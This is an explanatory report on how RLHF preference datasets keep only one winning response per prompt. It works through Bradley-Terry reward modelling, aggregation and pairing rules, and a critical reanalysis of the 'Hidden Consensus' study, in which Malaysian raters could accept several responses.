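# What preference data lose when only one winning response is kept

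## How preference labels are reduced to one winning response

Preference data record which of several language model responses people prefer. Developers use these data to tune a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, a practice known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To create the data, one or more models write responses to a prompt, which is a question or instruction a user might type. Raters, usually paid contractors, label the responses, and the developer turns the labels into training examples. People often find more than one response acceptable, but the training examples tend to name a single winner per prompt, so they can leave out other responses that raters would have been happy with.

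*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then tuned GPT-3 to write responses that score highly. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), tunes the language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

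The three common formats for preference labels are ranking responses, scoring each response on its own, and picking the better of two. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts the last among the simplest and most common forms of feedback. Labels in any of these formats usually end up as pairs, because the standard training formula takes pairs.

### From labels to scores

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depend on the difference between two scores:

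$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88.

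To train a reward model, developers choose the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. Training averages this over all pairs. If the two scores are equal the loss is 0.69; if the winner leads by two points it falls to 0.13; if the winner trails by two points it rises to 2.13. It never reaches zero, so a single pair always pushes the two scores further apart, however close the rater thought them.

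The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged, and no point on the scale means "acceptable". Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

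*Llama 2* (2023) reports that in Meta's safety data, both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in the remaining 18%. Every pair still had one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, and the ranking loss has the same form for all of them. A safe response may still be unacceptable because it is useless, but a "rejected" label alone does not mean that anyone found the response bad.

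A developer can lose an accepted response when wording the question to the rater, merging several raters' answers, or building training pairs.

Suppose a user asks how to thank a neighbour who fed the cat for a week. Response A suggests a card and a small gift, response B a dinner invitation, and response C saying nothing. Three raters judge each response separately. All three accept A, raters 1 and 2 also accept B, and nobody accepts C, so the acceptance counts are 3, 2 and 0.

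### The question put to the rater

Suppose the developer had instead asked each rater for one favourite. Raters 1 and 3 name A and rater 2 names B, so the counts become 2, 1 and 0. The record now contains three choices instead of five acceptances, and it no longer shows that rater 1 would also have accepted the dinner or that rater 2 would also have accepted the card.

Picking one winning response is a forced choice, a task in which the rater must select exactly one option even if several seem right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, contrast it with asking for a response set, which is all the options a rater considers reasonable. They call a task underspecified when raters could hold more distinct response sets than the form has options. For example, a yes/no question is underspecified if a rater may think both answers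 are reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option fixes this if raters are told to choose it exactly when they find both answers reasonable.

Preference datasets usually force raters to choose between responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers for Anthropic's early assistant saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. Meta's raters had to choose even when their verdict was "negligibly better / unsure". *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback, gave its human raters four options and no tie, although some pairs differed only in punctuation. About 18% of the labels were "slightly better", and the experiments treated these as ordinary preferences. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) suggests that so few human datasets allow indifference because such a label seems to carry no useful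 information about the two responses.

The labels that raters give under this pressure are hard to learn from. In *Llama 2*, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with the raters on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure", where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already reported that pairs of similar outputs have no unambiguous right answer, and that labelers who understand the task alike and try to be consistent still disagree. These results suggest that the winner of a close pair is often nearly arbitrary, though they don't prove that the raters would have accepted both responses.

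### Merging several raters' answers

When several people judge responses to the same prompt, the developer has to combine their judgments. Single-winner aggregation is any rule that turns those judgments into one winning response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe majority vote as the standard rule. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that developers currently train reward models to predict the majority label and filter out or downweight items on which raters disagree strongly.

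A developer who has acceptance judgments can instead pick the response that the most raters accepted. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let raters in Malaysia accept any number of responses and state this rule in terms of shares. If $k_y$ of the $n$ raters accept response $y$, its acceptance share is $k_y/n$. The response with the largest share wins, and an arbitrary rule breaks ties.

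In the cat example, both rules select A, and the merged label omits B although two of the three raters accept it. But the rules can disagree. If rater 1 had also liked the dinner best, all three raters would still accept A and two would still accept B, but B would win the vote by two to one.

Some developers combine raters' scores instead of only counting which response each rater preferred. In NVIDIA's dataset HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five raters score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), on a scale without a zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, keep the three scores that agree most and exclude the pair if these differ by more than two points. Otherwise, they average the three scores and round to the nearest whole number. Scores of +1, +1 and −1, for example, average one third, which rounds to 0. NVIDIA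 releases pairs with a 0 in the dataset but leaves them out of reward-model training. The reward model therefore trains only on pairs where all three retained raters prefer the same response, because scores on opposite sides of zero either differ by more than two points, which excludes the pair, or are −1 and +1, which always produce an average that rounds to 0.

A gentler way to merge is to keep the vote share, the fraction of raters who prefer one response of a pair to the other. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, although it too discards pairs that split exactly evenly. With a vote share $p$ for the first response and a score gap $d$ between the first and the second, the loss that Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, set out becomes

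$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

and it is smallest where $\sigma(d) = p$. For A against B in the original example, $p$ is 2/3 and the best gap is $\log 2$, about 0.69 points. With the majority label, $p$ is 1 and there is no best gap at all, only a wider one. So the vote share restrains the reward model, but it does not bring the missing acceptances back. B's share of the votes is one third, while two thirds of the raters accept it.

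### Making training pairs

The Bradley–Terry loss for a single choice needs a winner and a loser, so it cannot handle ties, though other loss functions can. The simplest remedy is to discard them. OpenAI's labelling interface encouraged raters to give similar outputs the same rank, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped those ties when they trained the reward model. Meta went further and also dropped weak preferences. Raters for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) marked each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and Meta trained only on the top two grades. Liu and colleagues object that discarding the other grades wastes labels somebody has paid for, and that merging "significantly better" with "better" also loses information.

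A decent argument for discarding close judgments is that they are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The inconsistent judgments were the "slightly better" ones, so the researchers tested models only on pairs marked "much better". The sample is tiny, but the reasoning is common. It treats instability as noise, although a rater who accepts both responses would also have good reason to waver between them.

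Dropping a tie loses more information when a prompt has fewer responses. Nine ranked responses form 36 pairs, and two that tie with each other still appear as winners over every response ranked below them. When a prompt has only two responses, as in most of Meta's data, dropping the tied pair removes both responses from the data.

The other practice keeps the runner-up but labels it "rejected". UltraFeedback is a widely used dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four responses to each, which GPT-4 scored. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that its "binarized" version labels the response with the highest score "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". The second-best response therefore has a one in three chance of being rejected. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) points out that GPT-4 frequently gave the chosen and the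 rejected response identical scores. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the recipe for the open model family Tülu 3 avoids exact ties by drawing the rejected response only from those with a lower mean rating. A near-equal runner-up can still be rejected. An AI judge gave the ratings in both cases, so they document the procedure and not a loss of human acceptances. *MAPES* (November 2026), a paper on training for several values at once, still starts from the binarized pairs.

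For the three responses about the cat, with A as the winner, the choice of rule decides what B becomes.

| Rule for making pairs | Pairs from the example | What happens to B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner against one random other response | A over B, or A over C | "Rejected" half the time, otherwise absent |
| Winner against every other response | A over B, A over C | "Rejected", exactly like C |
| All pairs, in order of acceptances | A over B, A over C, B over C | "Rejected" once, "chosen" once |
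| All pairs, with A and B treated as a tie and dropped | A over C, B over C | "Chosen" over C, never compared with A |

Leaving a response out of the data affects a reward model differently from including it as a negative example. If B is absent, no term in the loss contains its score for this prompt, so the score depends on what the model has learned from other prompts. When B is instead the loser of a pair, training lowers its score relative to A's. With DPO, the same pair lowers the probability of writing B relative to that of writing A.

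Two of the three raters preferred A to B, so the negative label is not necessarily wrong, and both responses could still score well above C. But in the second row of the table, the data for this prompt do not distinguish a response that two people accepted from one that nobody accepted.

### Disagreement and multiple acceptance

A split vote doesn't show whether raters disagree about which responses are acceptable. Two groups of three raters might each vote two to one for A over B. In the first group, each rater accepts only the response they picked. In the second, all three accept both responses and choose based on a slight preference. Only the first group disagrees about what is acceptable, but both groups produce the same forced-choice record. Three raters may also all pick A when they would have accepted B too, in which case the record shows perfect agreement but omits a response they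 all accept. The disagreement rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often people accept several responses.

Most datasets can show that raters disagreed, but not whether they found both responses acceptable. Zhang and colleagues study "diverging preferences", where raters prefer different responses in the same pair, and exclude cases in which all the labels were ties or slight preferences. One of their two sources, HelpSteer2, comes closer to recording acceptability, because its raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. But the researchers derive preferences by subtracting one score from the other, so a 5 against a 4 looks the same as a 2 against a 1. A tie is also ambiguous, because two responses can be equally good when both are poor.

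Not every pick reflects an opinion. Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in ratings: real differences in how people understand the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of having to select one option when several seem reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues add the rater who has no preference and answers only because the form requires it. These cases all look the same in a table of forced choices. To begin to tell them apart, researchers have to ask about each response separately and store each rater's answers.

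## A study that let people accept any number of responses

For *Hidden Consensus*, which appeared in June 2026, Chua and colleagues asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. In 79% of the prompts, most raters accepted at least two of the responses, so keeping only one winner would have dropped a response that most raters accepted. This is direct evidence of the loss, though from a small sample. The 79% is also hard to interpret, because a simple chance model predicts almost the same number.

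### How the study worked

The researchers chose Malaysia because they expected people there to find different answers reasonable for historical, religious, linguistic or regional reasons. Their opening example is the question of when the country became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957. Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined, and many people in Sabah and Sarawak regard that anniversary as the true national day. A developer who keeps only the more widely accepted answer would discard 1963 and train a model to answer 1957.

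Chua and colleagues use the term "Preference-Validity Compression" for this reduction of several valid responses to a single training target. The two dates illustrate the idea and are not a result of the study. They are also an unusually easy case, because each date answers a different reading of the question and a good response could give both.

To find realistic topics, the team collected 692,919 short passages from a Malaysian web forum, Reddit, Threads and YouTube podcasts. From these they drew 150 topics on culture, language and local policy, and had the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash write prompts about them in the voices of 20 invented personas, such as "Outraged Citizen" and "Cynical Watchdog". One prompt concerns the use of Malay in a private company, and another solidarity with Gaza at work. The team wanted situations in which a person's background might affect what they find acceptable,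 so the results do not carry over to requests for a recipe or a bug fix.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote response A with instructions to agree with the position in the prompt, GPT-5-Nano wrote B with instructions to disagree, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview wrote C with instructions to weigh both sides. The models did not always comply, and they sometimes hedged on sensitive prompts, so the researchers treat A, B and C simply as three candidates. Because the letter, the model and the intended stance always go together, nobody can tell which of them explains a difference between the responses.

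The team selected 44 of the 53 people who registered, and 20 remained after task completion, quality filtering and record matching. Nine were Chinese, five Malay, two Indian and four from indigenous groups of East Malaysia. The team randomly assigned each prompt to three of them. Participants read that there was no single correct answer, that the researchers expected disagreement, and that they could accept any number of responses, including none. They also wrote a short justification for every rating.

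The team started with 371 prompts and kept the 107 that were coherent and had a full set of ratings from three people. These prompts yielded 321 judgments, each consisting of one person's decisions about all three responses to one prompt, for a total of 963 accept-or-reject ratings.

### What the raters accepted

The raters accepted 625 of the 963 responses they saw, or 65%. They accepted all three responses in 85 judgments, two in 140, one in 90 and none in 6. They therefore accepted more than one response in 70.1% of the judgments.

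With three raters, a majority means at least two. Chua and colleagues found two or more majority-accepted responses in 85 of the 107 prompts (79.4%), exactly one in 21, and none in the remaining prompt. They call an accepted alternative (a majority-accepted response that does not win) "hidden consensus". A majority accepted A in 79 prompts, B in 80 and C in 73, or 232 in total. Only 106 of these can be winners, one for each prompt with a majority-accepted response, which leaves 126 accepted alternatives.

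The researchers then picked the response with the highest acceptance share as the winner for each prompt. For each response, they counted the acceptances it received on prompts it won, since the rule discards all its other acceptances.

| Response | Acceptances | Prompts with majority acceptance | Prompts won | Acceptances kept | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 212 | 79 | 57 | 148 | 30% |
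| B | 220 | 80 | 36 | 99 | 55% |
| C | 193 | 73 | 14 | 39 | 80% |

Response A looks dominant by wins, but B has slightly more acceptances. Chua and colleagues conclude that keeping only one winner can change which response appears to have the broadest support. They also stress that C, which seems marginal by wins, loses four out of every five of its acceptances when only the winner is kept.

The study's robustness checks suggest that the pattern doesn't come from one topic or one generous rater. Counting only responses that all three raters accepted still leaves 23 prompts (21.5%) with more than one. Accepted alternatives appear in Malay and English prompts, and in prompts about governance, language identity, religion, labour and privacy. Every participant accepted more than one response per prompt on average, and 19 of the 20 varied how they chose from prompt to prompt. The checks don't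 explain why people accepted the responses they did.

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns $V(x)$, the set of responses to a prompt $x$ that are acceptable under some legitimate cultural, historical, linguistic, regional or normative frame. If $V(x)$ has more than one member, a single-winner rule cannot preserve it as a set, because a rule that outputs one response must leave out at least one member.

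The proposition follows from the definitions, so it doesn't show how often a prompt has several valid responses or what a reward model learns from the remaining data. The study records which responses two out of three raters accepted, not $V(x)$ itself. The accepted set might include a response that no legitimate frame supports, or omit one that only people from Sabah would defend. Someone still has to decide which frames are legitimate.

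### The loss that any single winner causes

The calculations in this part and the next two were done for this report, not by Chua and colleagues, and need only the totals above.

One winner can keep at most three acceptances, one from each rater. Over 107 prompts that makes 321, while the raters gave 625. Any rule that keeps one response per prompt must therefore discard at least

$$625 - 321 = 304 \quad \text{acceptances, or } 304/625 = 48.6\%.$$

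The winners in the study kept 148 + 99 + 39 = 286 acceptances, so the actual loss was 339, or 54.2%. About nine-tenths of that loss was unavoidable because people accepted roughly two responses each and the rule kept only one. The other 35 acceptances were lost because some winners were not accepted by all three raters. The rule always picks the response with the most acceptances, so no other way of picking one response per prompt could have kept more than 286.

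At least 275 of the 339 discarded acceptances (81%) were for responses that a majority accepted, so most did not reflect one person's unusual taste. The 126 accepted alternatives had at least two acceptances each, for a total of at least 252. In each of the 23 prompts with several unanimously accepted responses, at least one alternative had a third acceptance, which adds at least 23.

### What independent raters would have produced

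"Consensus" suggests that the raters saw the same merit in a response. One way to test this is to estimate how many majorities would appear if the raters shared only a general readiness to accept responses.

Suppose that every rater accepts A with probability 212/321 = 0.660, B with probability 220/321 = 0.685 and C with probability 193/321 = 0.601. The prompt makes no difference, and each decision is independent of every other. If $p$ is the probability that one rater accepts a response, the probability that at least two of three accept it is

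$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

This gives 0.732 for A, 0.765 for B and 0.650 for C. The probability that at least two of the three responses win a majority is then

$$q_Aq_B + q_Aq_C + q_Bq_C - 2q_Aq_Bq_C = 0.5605 + 0.4759 + 0.4973 - 0.7284 = 0.805.$$

Each of the three products includes the case in which all the responses win a majority, so the last term corrects for counting that case three times instead of once. Multiplying 0.805 by 107 gives 86 prompts, compared with 85 in the study.

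The same assumptions come close to the other published totals too.

| Quantity | Observed | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with two or more majority-accepted responses | 85 | 86.2 |
| Prompts with exactly one | 21 | 18.5 |
| Prompts with none | 1 | 2.4 |
| Prompts with several unanimously accepted responses | 23 | 19.8 |
| Prompts with no unique winner | 44 | 48.8 |
| Judgments that accept more than one response | 225 | 230.3 |

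A high acceptance rate alone can produce most of this result. When each rater accepts two-thirds of the responses, at least two of three raters will usually accept any given response, whether or not they share a reason. If the raters had tossed a fair coin for each response, half of the prompts would still have had two or more responses accepted by a majority.

The acceptances could still be meaningful. The table would look much the same if every response in the study really were acceptable to about 65% of people like these raters, in which case most of the discarded responses would have true majority support. It would also look much the same if the raters had marked two in three responses as acceptable without reading them. The 79% is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't enough by itself to conclude that raters recognised the same local or cultural reasons for accepting a response.

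The number of winners accepted by all three raters suggests slight agreement among raters. The 107 winners received 286 acceptances in total, and only one prompt had no majority-accepted response, so all three raters must have accepted 73 or 74 of the winners. If raters judged independently, about 67 prompts would be expected to have at least one unanimously accepted response. Raters who shared some view of which responses were good would produce an excess of this kind, but chance alone moves the figure by about five prompts in either direction. An agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance, would test this more directly, but the paper does not give one.

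### Ties and the apparent lead of response A

In 44 of the 107 prompts, two or three responses tied for the highest acceptance count. Chua and colleagues do not state what rule they used to pick one winner from each tie.

A likely explanation is that ties went to the earlier letter. The standard function for finding a maximum in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, returns the first of several equal values. A program that used it on responses stored in the order A, B, C would favour A in ties, even if nobody intended that.

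The independence model can show how much this would matter. With the acceptance rates above, the number of raters who accept each response has these probabilities:

| Raters who accept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.204 | 0.287 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.443 | 0.432 |
| 3 | 0.288 | 0.322 | 0.217 |

If ties go to the earlier letter, A wins whenever neither B nor C has more acceptances. Writing $K$ for the number of raters who accept a response,

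$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} P(K_A = k)\,P(K_B \le k)\,P(K_C \le k).$$

For $k = 3$ the term is 0.288, because neither B nor C can have more than three acceptances. For $k = 2$ it is 0.444 × 0.678 × 0.783 = 0.236, for $k = 1$ it is 0.019, and for $k = 0$ it is close to zero. The sum is 0.543, or 58 expected wins for A in 107 prompts. B has to beat A outright but may tie with C, which gives 0.325, or 35 wins. C has to beat both, which gives 0.132, or 14 wins. The observed wins were 57 for A, 36 for B and 14 for C.

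Changing only the rule for ties changes the picture completely.

| | Wins for A, B, C | Discarded shares for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 57, 36, 14 | 30%, 55%, 80% |
| Independence, ties to the earlier letter | 58, 35, 14 | 32%, 57%, 80% |
| Independence, ties broken at random | 37, 41, 29 | 54%, 51%, 62% |
| Independence, ties to the later letter | 20, 39, 48 | 73%, 52%, 40% |

The total loss is the same in all three model rows because tied responses have equal numbers of acceptances, so the total doesn't depend on which one is kept. But the split between the letters depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. A's apparent dominance and the 80% figure for C may both come mostly from tie-breaking.

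This is an inference from a close fit, and another rule combined with real differences between prompts could produce similar counts. Anyone with the individual ratings could check it in minutes. Until then, the claim that aggregation reversed the ranking of A and B is weak, because B leads by only 8 acceptances out of 321 judgments and by 80 to 79 in majority-accepted prompts.

Whatever rule the researchers used, one that favours the earlier letter would favour the writing style of DeepSeek's model, which always wrote response A. A reward model trained on these winners would learn a preference that no rater had expressed. Shuffling the responses before choosing a winner avoids this bias but still discards one of two equally accepted responses.

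### The reasons raters gave

Chua and colleagues recognise that a count of acceptances cannot explain why raters accepted a response, and they use the written justifications to argue that raters had coherent reasons. In one of their four examples, about the use of Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted response B, which gave practical advice. Two also accepted C, because it explained the tension between national language identity and how private companies communicate. In another example, about a village proverb, all three accepted A's advice, and two also accepted B, which explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult.

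These sensible reasons suggest that not everyone was clicking at random. But the researchers chose only four examples for 85 prompts and paraphrased the reasons. They do not count how many justifications mention a local or cultural frame. Some of the reasons would also fit almost any good answer. In the Gaza example, raters accepted C because it balanced moral principle with career obligations and offered realistic options, which a reader from anywhere might appreciate.

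In all four examples, three people accepted the winner, so the two who accepted the alternative also accepted the winner. The examples therefore show people who each found several responses acceptable, rather than one group holding to a frame that another group rejects.

The paper argues on fairness grounds that discarding hidden consensus removes valid minority or alternative frames from training. In 73 or 74 of the 107 prompts, all three raters accepted the winner. Dropping the alternatives in those prompts still loses information about the range of good responses, but it leaves each rater with a response they accept. Prompts where the winner satisfied two raters and the third accepted only something else would be stronger evidence of unfairness, but their number can't be determined from the published totals.

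Some of the responses may also have been similar. The research team labelled the stance of each response, most often as "pluralist" (404 occurrences), "pragmatist" (310) or "institutionalist" (176). No other label occurs more than 15 times. The labels are rough, because five team members assigned them without resolving their disagreements. Still, if two responses both give balanced and practical advice, a rater can accept both without moving between two cultural frames.

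A more general weakness of written reasons is that people can produce good ones for choices they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, the page that asked for a justification secretly showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants did not notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and the justifications they then wrote were indistinguishable in length and timing from genuine ones.

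One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it described Lucifer as a planet. Wu also found justifications that matched the participant's original choice, so not all the reasons were invented. The task also differs from that of Chua and colleagues, whose raters judged every response separately and saw no swaps. The experiment shows that a fluent reason is weak evidence of a settled judgment. People who found both responses acceptable might also fail to notice the swap, but Wu did not ask participants whether they found both acceptable.

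### Whether raters accepted too readily

To address the objection that some people accept nearly everything, Chua and colleagues compared two numbers for each participant. Selection breadth, the average number of responses the person accepted per prompt, ranged from 1.33 to 2.69. The consensus alignment rate, the share of the person's acceptances that fell on majority-accepted responses, ranged from 71% to 100%. The researchers found no detectable correlation between the two ($r = -0.09$, $p = 0.71$) and concluded that people who accepted more responses did not tend to choose ones with less support.

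The test is weaker than it sounds, because the majority includes the participant's own vote. Once a person accepts a response, only one of the other two raters has to accept it for the response to reach two out of three. If raters accept responses independently, that happens with probability $1 - (1-p)^2$, which is 0.885 for A, 0.901 for B and 0.841 for C. Someone who accepted every response without reading it would score about 88%, well inside the observed range. A rater who accepted few responses at random would also score about the same as one who accepted many, so indiscriminate acceptance would also produce a correlation near zero.

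With only 20 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.51 to 0.37. A more informative test would leave out the participant's own vote and check whether the other two raters accept a response more often when the participant accepted it than when the participant rejected it. There should be a clear difference if raters are careful and have similar standards, and none if they accept at random.

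The form of the question can also raise the acceptance rate. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* describes a 2018 experiment in which 4,581 US adults reported unpleasant events such as losing a job. Half ticked everything that applied on a list, and the other half answered a separate yes-or-no question about each event. Separate questions raised the reported rates by 8 percentage points on average.

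Pew considers the higher figures more accurate, because people have little reason to invent misfortunes and some reason to leave them out. That argument applies less well to opinions, because some people tend to agree with whatever they are asked. In an earlier Pew experiment on personal traits, 78% of respondents endorsed a statement about honour and duty when asked about it separately, but only 44% ticked it on a list. Chua and colleagues asked about each response separately, and judging a response "acceptable" is more like giving an opinion than reporting an event. If a list had lowered all three acceptance rates by 8 points, the independence model would predict several majority-accepted responses in 65% of prompts instead of 80%. Having to justify each rating may have discouraged careless agreement, but the study has no condition without that requirement.

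### Acceptable does not mean equally good

A developer might agree with everything so far and still defend keeping only one winner. Preference training is meant to make responses better, and a person can accept two responses while strongly preferring one. On this view, the reward model should learn that preference.

There is evidence that people rank responses they have rated alike. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares scores from 1 to 7 for each response with direct comparisons that allowed the answer "equal", using the same 500 pairs of responses. The two responses had equal scores in 40.8% of the pairs. In about two-thirds of those (27.5 of the 40.8 percentage points), the direct comparison still favoured one response. An accept-or-reject question has two grades instead of seven, so it must hide at least as many differences.

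However, the direct comparison is not a perfect standard. In 17.5% of all pairs in the same data, people called the two responses equal even though their scores differed. Neither format captures all the information in the other.

The objection is also weaker for some prompts in *Hidden Consensus* than for others. The totals imply that the top responses tied in 43 or 44 of the 85 prompts with several majority-accepted responses, so the counts give no reason to prefer the winner in those prompts. In the other 41 or 42, all three raters accepted the winner and two of them accepted the alternative. A lead of one rater is weak evidence of better quality. Even if every rater had the same 65% chance of accepting either response, the two responses would receive unequal counts about two-thirds of the time.

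The objection limits what the study can claim, but it doesn't justify the single-winner rule. Chua and colleagues show that the rule discards acceptances, though they can't show that the other accepted responses were as good as the winners. Even if the winner was better, that is no reason to give another accepted response the same label as one nobody accepted.

The study also did not ask anyone for a favourite, so its winners may not be the responses most people would have picked. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can create the appearance of agreement, because the data will contain a winner whatever people think. That is plausible, but no raters made forced choices on the same prompts, so the study cannot measure how much apparent agreement the format creates or how much an ordinary preference dataset would have lost.

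### A design that would settle these points

The missing comparison requires asking the same people both kinds of question about the same options, as one election study did. Laslier and Vander Straeten (2003, *Approval Voting*) set up experimental voting booths in two French towns during the first round of the 2002 presidential election. After casting an official vote for one of 16 candidates, people could fill in a second ballot and approve of as many candidates as they liked. About 80% of voters, 2,597 people, took part. They approved of 3.15 candidates on average, and only 11% of the valid ballots named exactly one.

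In the town of Orsay, 36.2% of participants approved of Jacques Chirac and 35.2% approved of François Bayrou, but Chirac received 18.8% of the official votes and Bayrou 10.3%. Limiting each person to one vote hid most of Bayrou's support, though it revealed Chirac's advantage among people who might have accepted either candidate, which the approvals did not show.

Laslier and Vander Straeten could estimate that advantage because they had both records. In their model, a voter who approves of the set of candidates $B$ votes for candidate $c$ in that set with probability

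$$\frac{\lambda_c}{\sum_{d \in B} \lambda_d},$$

where $\lambda_c$ is a weight for how readily approval of the candidate turns into a vote. Chirac's weight is 1 and Bayrou's is 0.49, so a voter who approved of only those two would choose Chirac about 67% of the time. People vote tactically in elections, which raters of AI responses have little reason to do, so the weights would mean something slightly different there. The same analysis would still show how far accepted responses differ in appeal.

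*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) comes close to this design. Its 33 annotators scored responses singly from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev shuffled the items between the two tasks and let annotators say they had no preference. The two tasks gave the same result for 60% of the pairs. In another 28% only one task produced a preference, and in the remaining 12% the preferences were opposite. So even the same people judging the same text give somewhat different answers when the question changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev did not ask annotators whether a score of, say, 3 meant that the response was acceptable.

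In a follow-up to *Hidden Consensus*, each rater could accept or reject every response and also have to pick one favourite. Half of the raters would do the accept-or-reject task first, and the other half would pick a favourite first. Also asking how much better the favourite was would address the objection about quality. The researchers should randomise which model writes which response and the order in which raters see the responses. Including a few deliberately bad responses, such as a fluent answer to a different prompt, would reveal any raters who accept everything.

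Three raters per prompt are too few to estimate how widely people accept a response. If the true rate is 65%, the standard error is about 28 percentage points with three raters and about 10 with 25. The dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) shows that collecting 25 ratings per response is feasible, at least for a modest number of prompts. For 50 open-ended prompts, it contains 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses and 25 human judgments for each of 10 pairs of responses. The ratings use a quality scale from 1 to 5, which doesn't specify which scores count as acceptable.

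But more raters would change the meaning of the headline figure. Suppose again that each rater has an independent 65% chance of accepting each response. With 25 raters per prompt, about 99% of prompts would have two or more majority-accepted responses, compared with about 80% with three raters. The percentage would rise even though nobody's opinions had changed. A study with more raters should report how acceptance shares vary between responses, as well as how many responses a majority accepts.

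The researchers could also ask some raters again after a few days to see whether their answers change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%) where they had first marked a response as slightly better, and in 34 of 46 (73.9%) where they had marked it as much better. Nobody knows whether accept-or-reject ratings are steadier than these preferences. If they are not, many of the two-to-one majorities in *Hidden Consensus* could disappear if the same people answered again.

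A study can test whether shared cultural reasons explain the acceptances only if its design takes raters' backgrounds into account. Chua and colleagues assigned prompts without regard to background, and they suggest that 79% is probably an underestimate because the people who would have defended a regional answer may never have seen it. A larger study could give every prompt to several people from Sabah and Sarawak and several from Peninsular Malaysia. If people accept "1963" because of regional history, those from the same region should agree about it more often than those from different regions.

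## Disagreement and ties in existing preference datasets

*Hidden Consensus* covers 107 prompts, while public preference datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of judgments. Few of those judgments record which responses a rater would accept, but the datasets do show where raters preferred different responses or called two responses equal. Split votes and ties are only indirect evidence of what raters would accept, because neither shows that raters found both responses acceptable. How much they reveal depends on which answers the rating form allowed.

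### What each label format can reveal

Suppose two raters both slightly prefer response A to response B, but one would be happy with either and the other thinks both are bad. Under five label formats, they would answer as follows.

| Format | Rater who accepts both | Rater who rejects both | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | A | Whether the choice was close, and whether either response is acceptable |
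| Choice with ties | A, or a tie | A, or a tie | Whether tied responses are both good or both bad |
| Strength of preference | A is slightly better | A is slightly better | Whether either response is acceptable |
| Separate ratings from 1 to 5 | 5 and 4 | 2 and 1 | Which scores count as acceptable |
| Free acceptance | A and B | Neither | Which accepted response is better |

Only separate ratings and free acceptance tell these two people apart. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, used free acceptance. Annotators who checked its materials selected every acceptable reply. They could also mark that they were uncertain, which the researchers kept separate from accepting nothing. Without that option, a rater who can't decide has to accept or reject the reply anyway.

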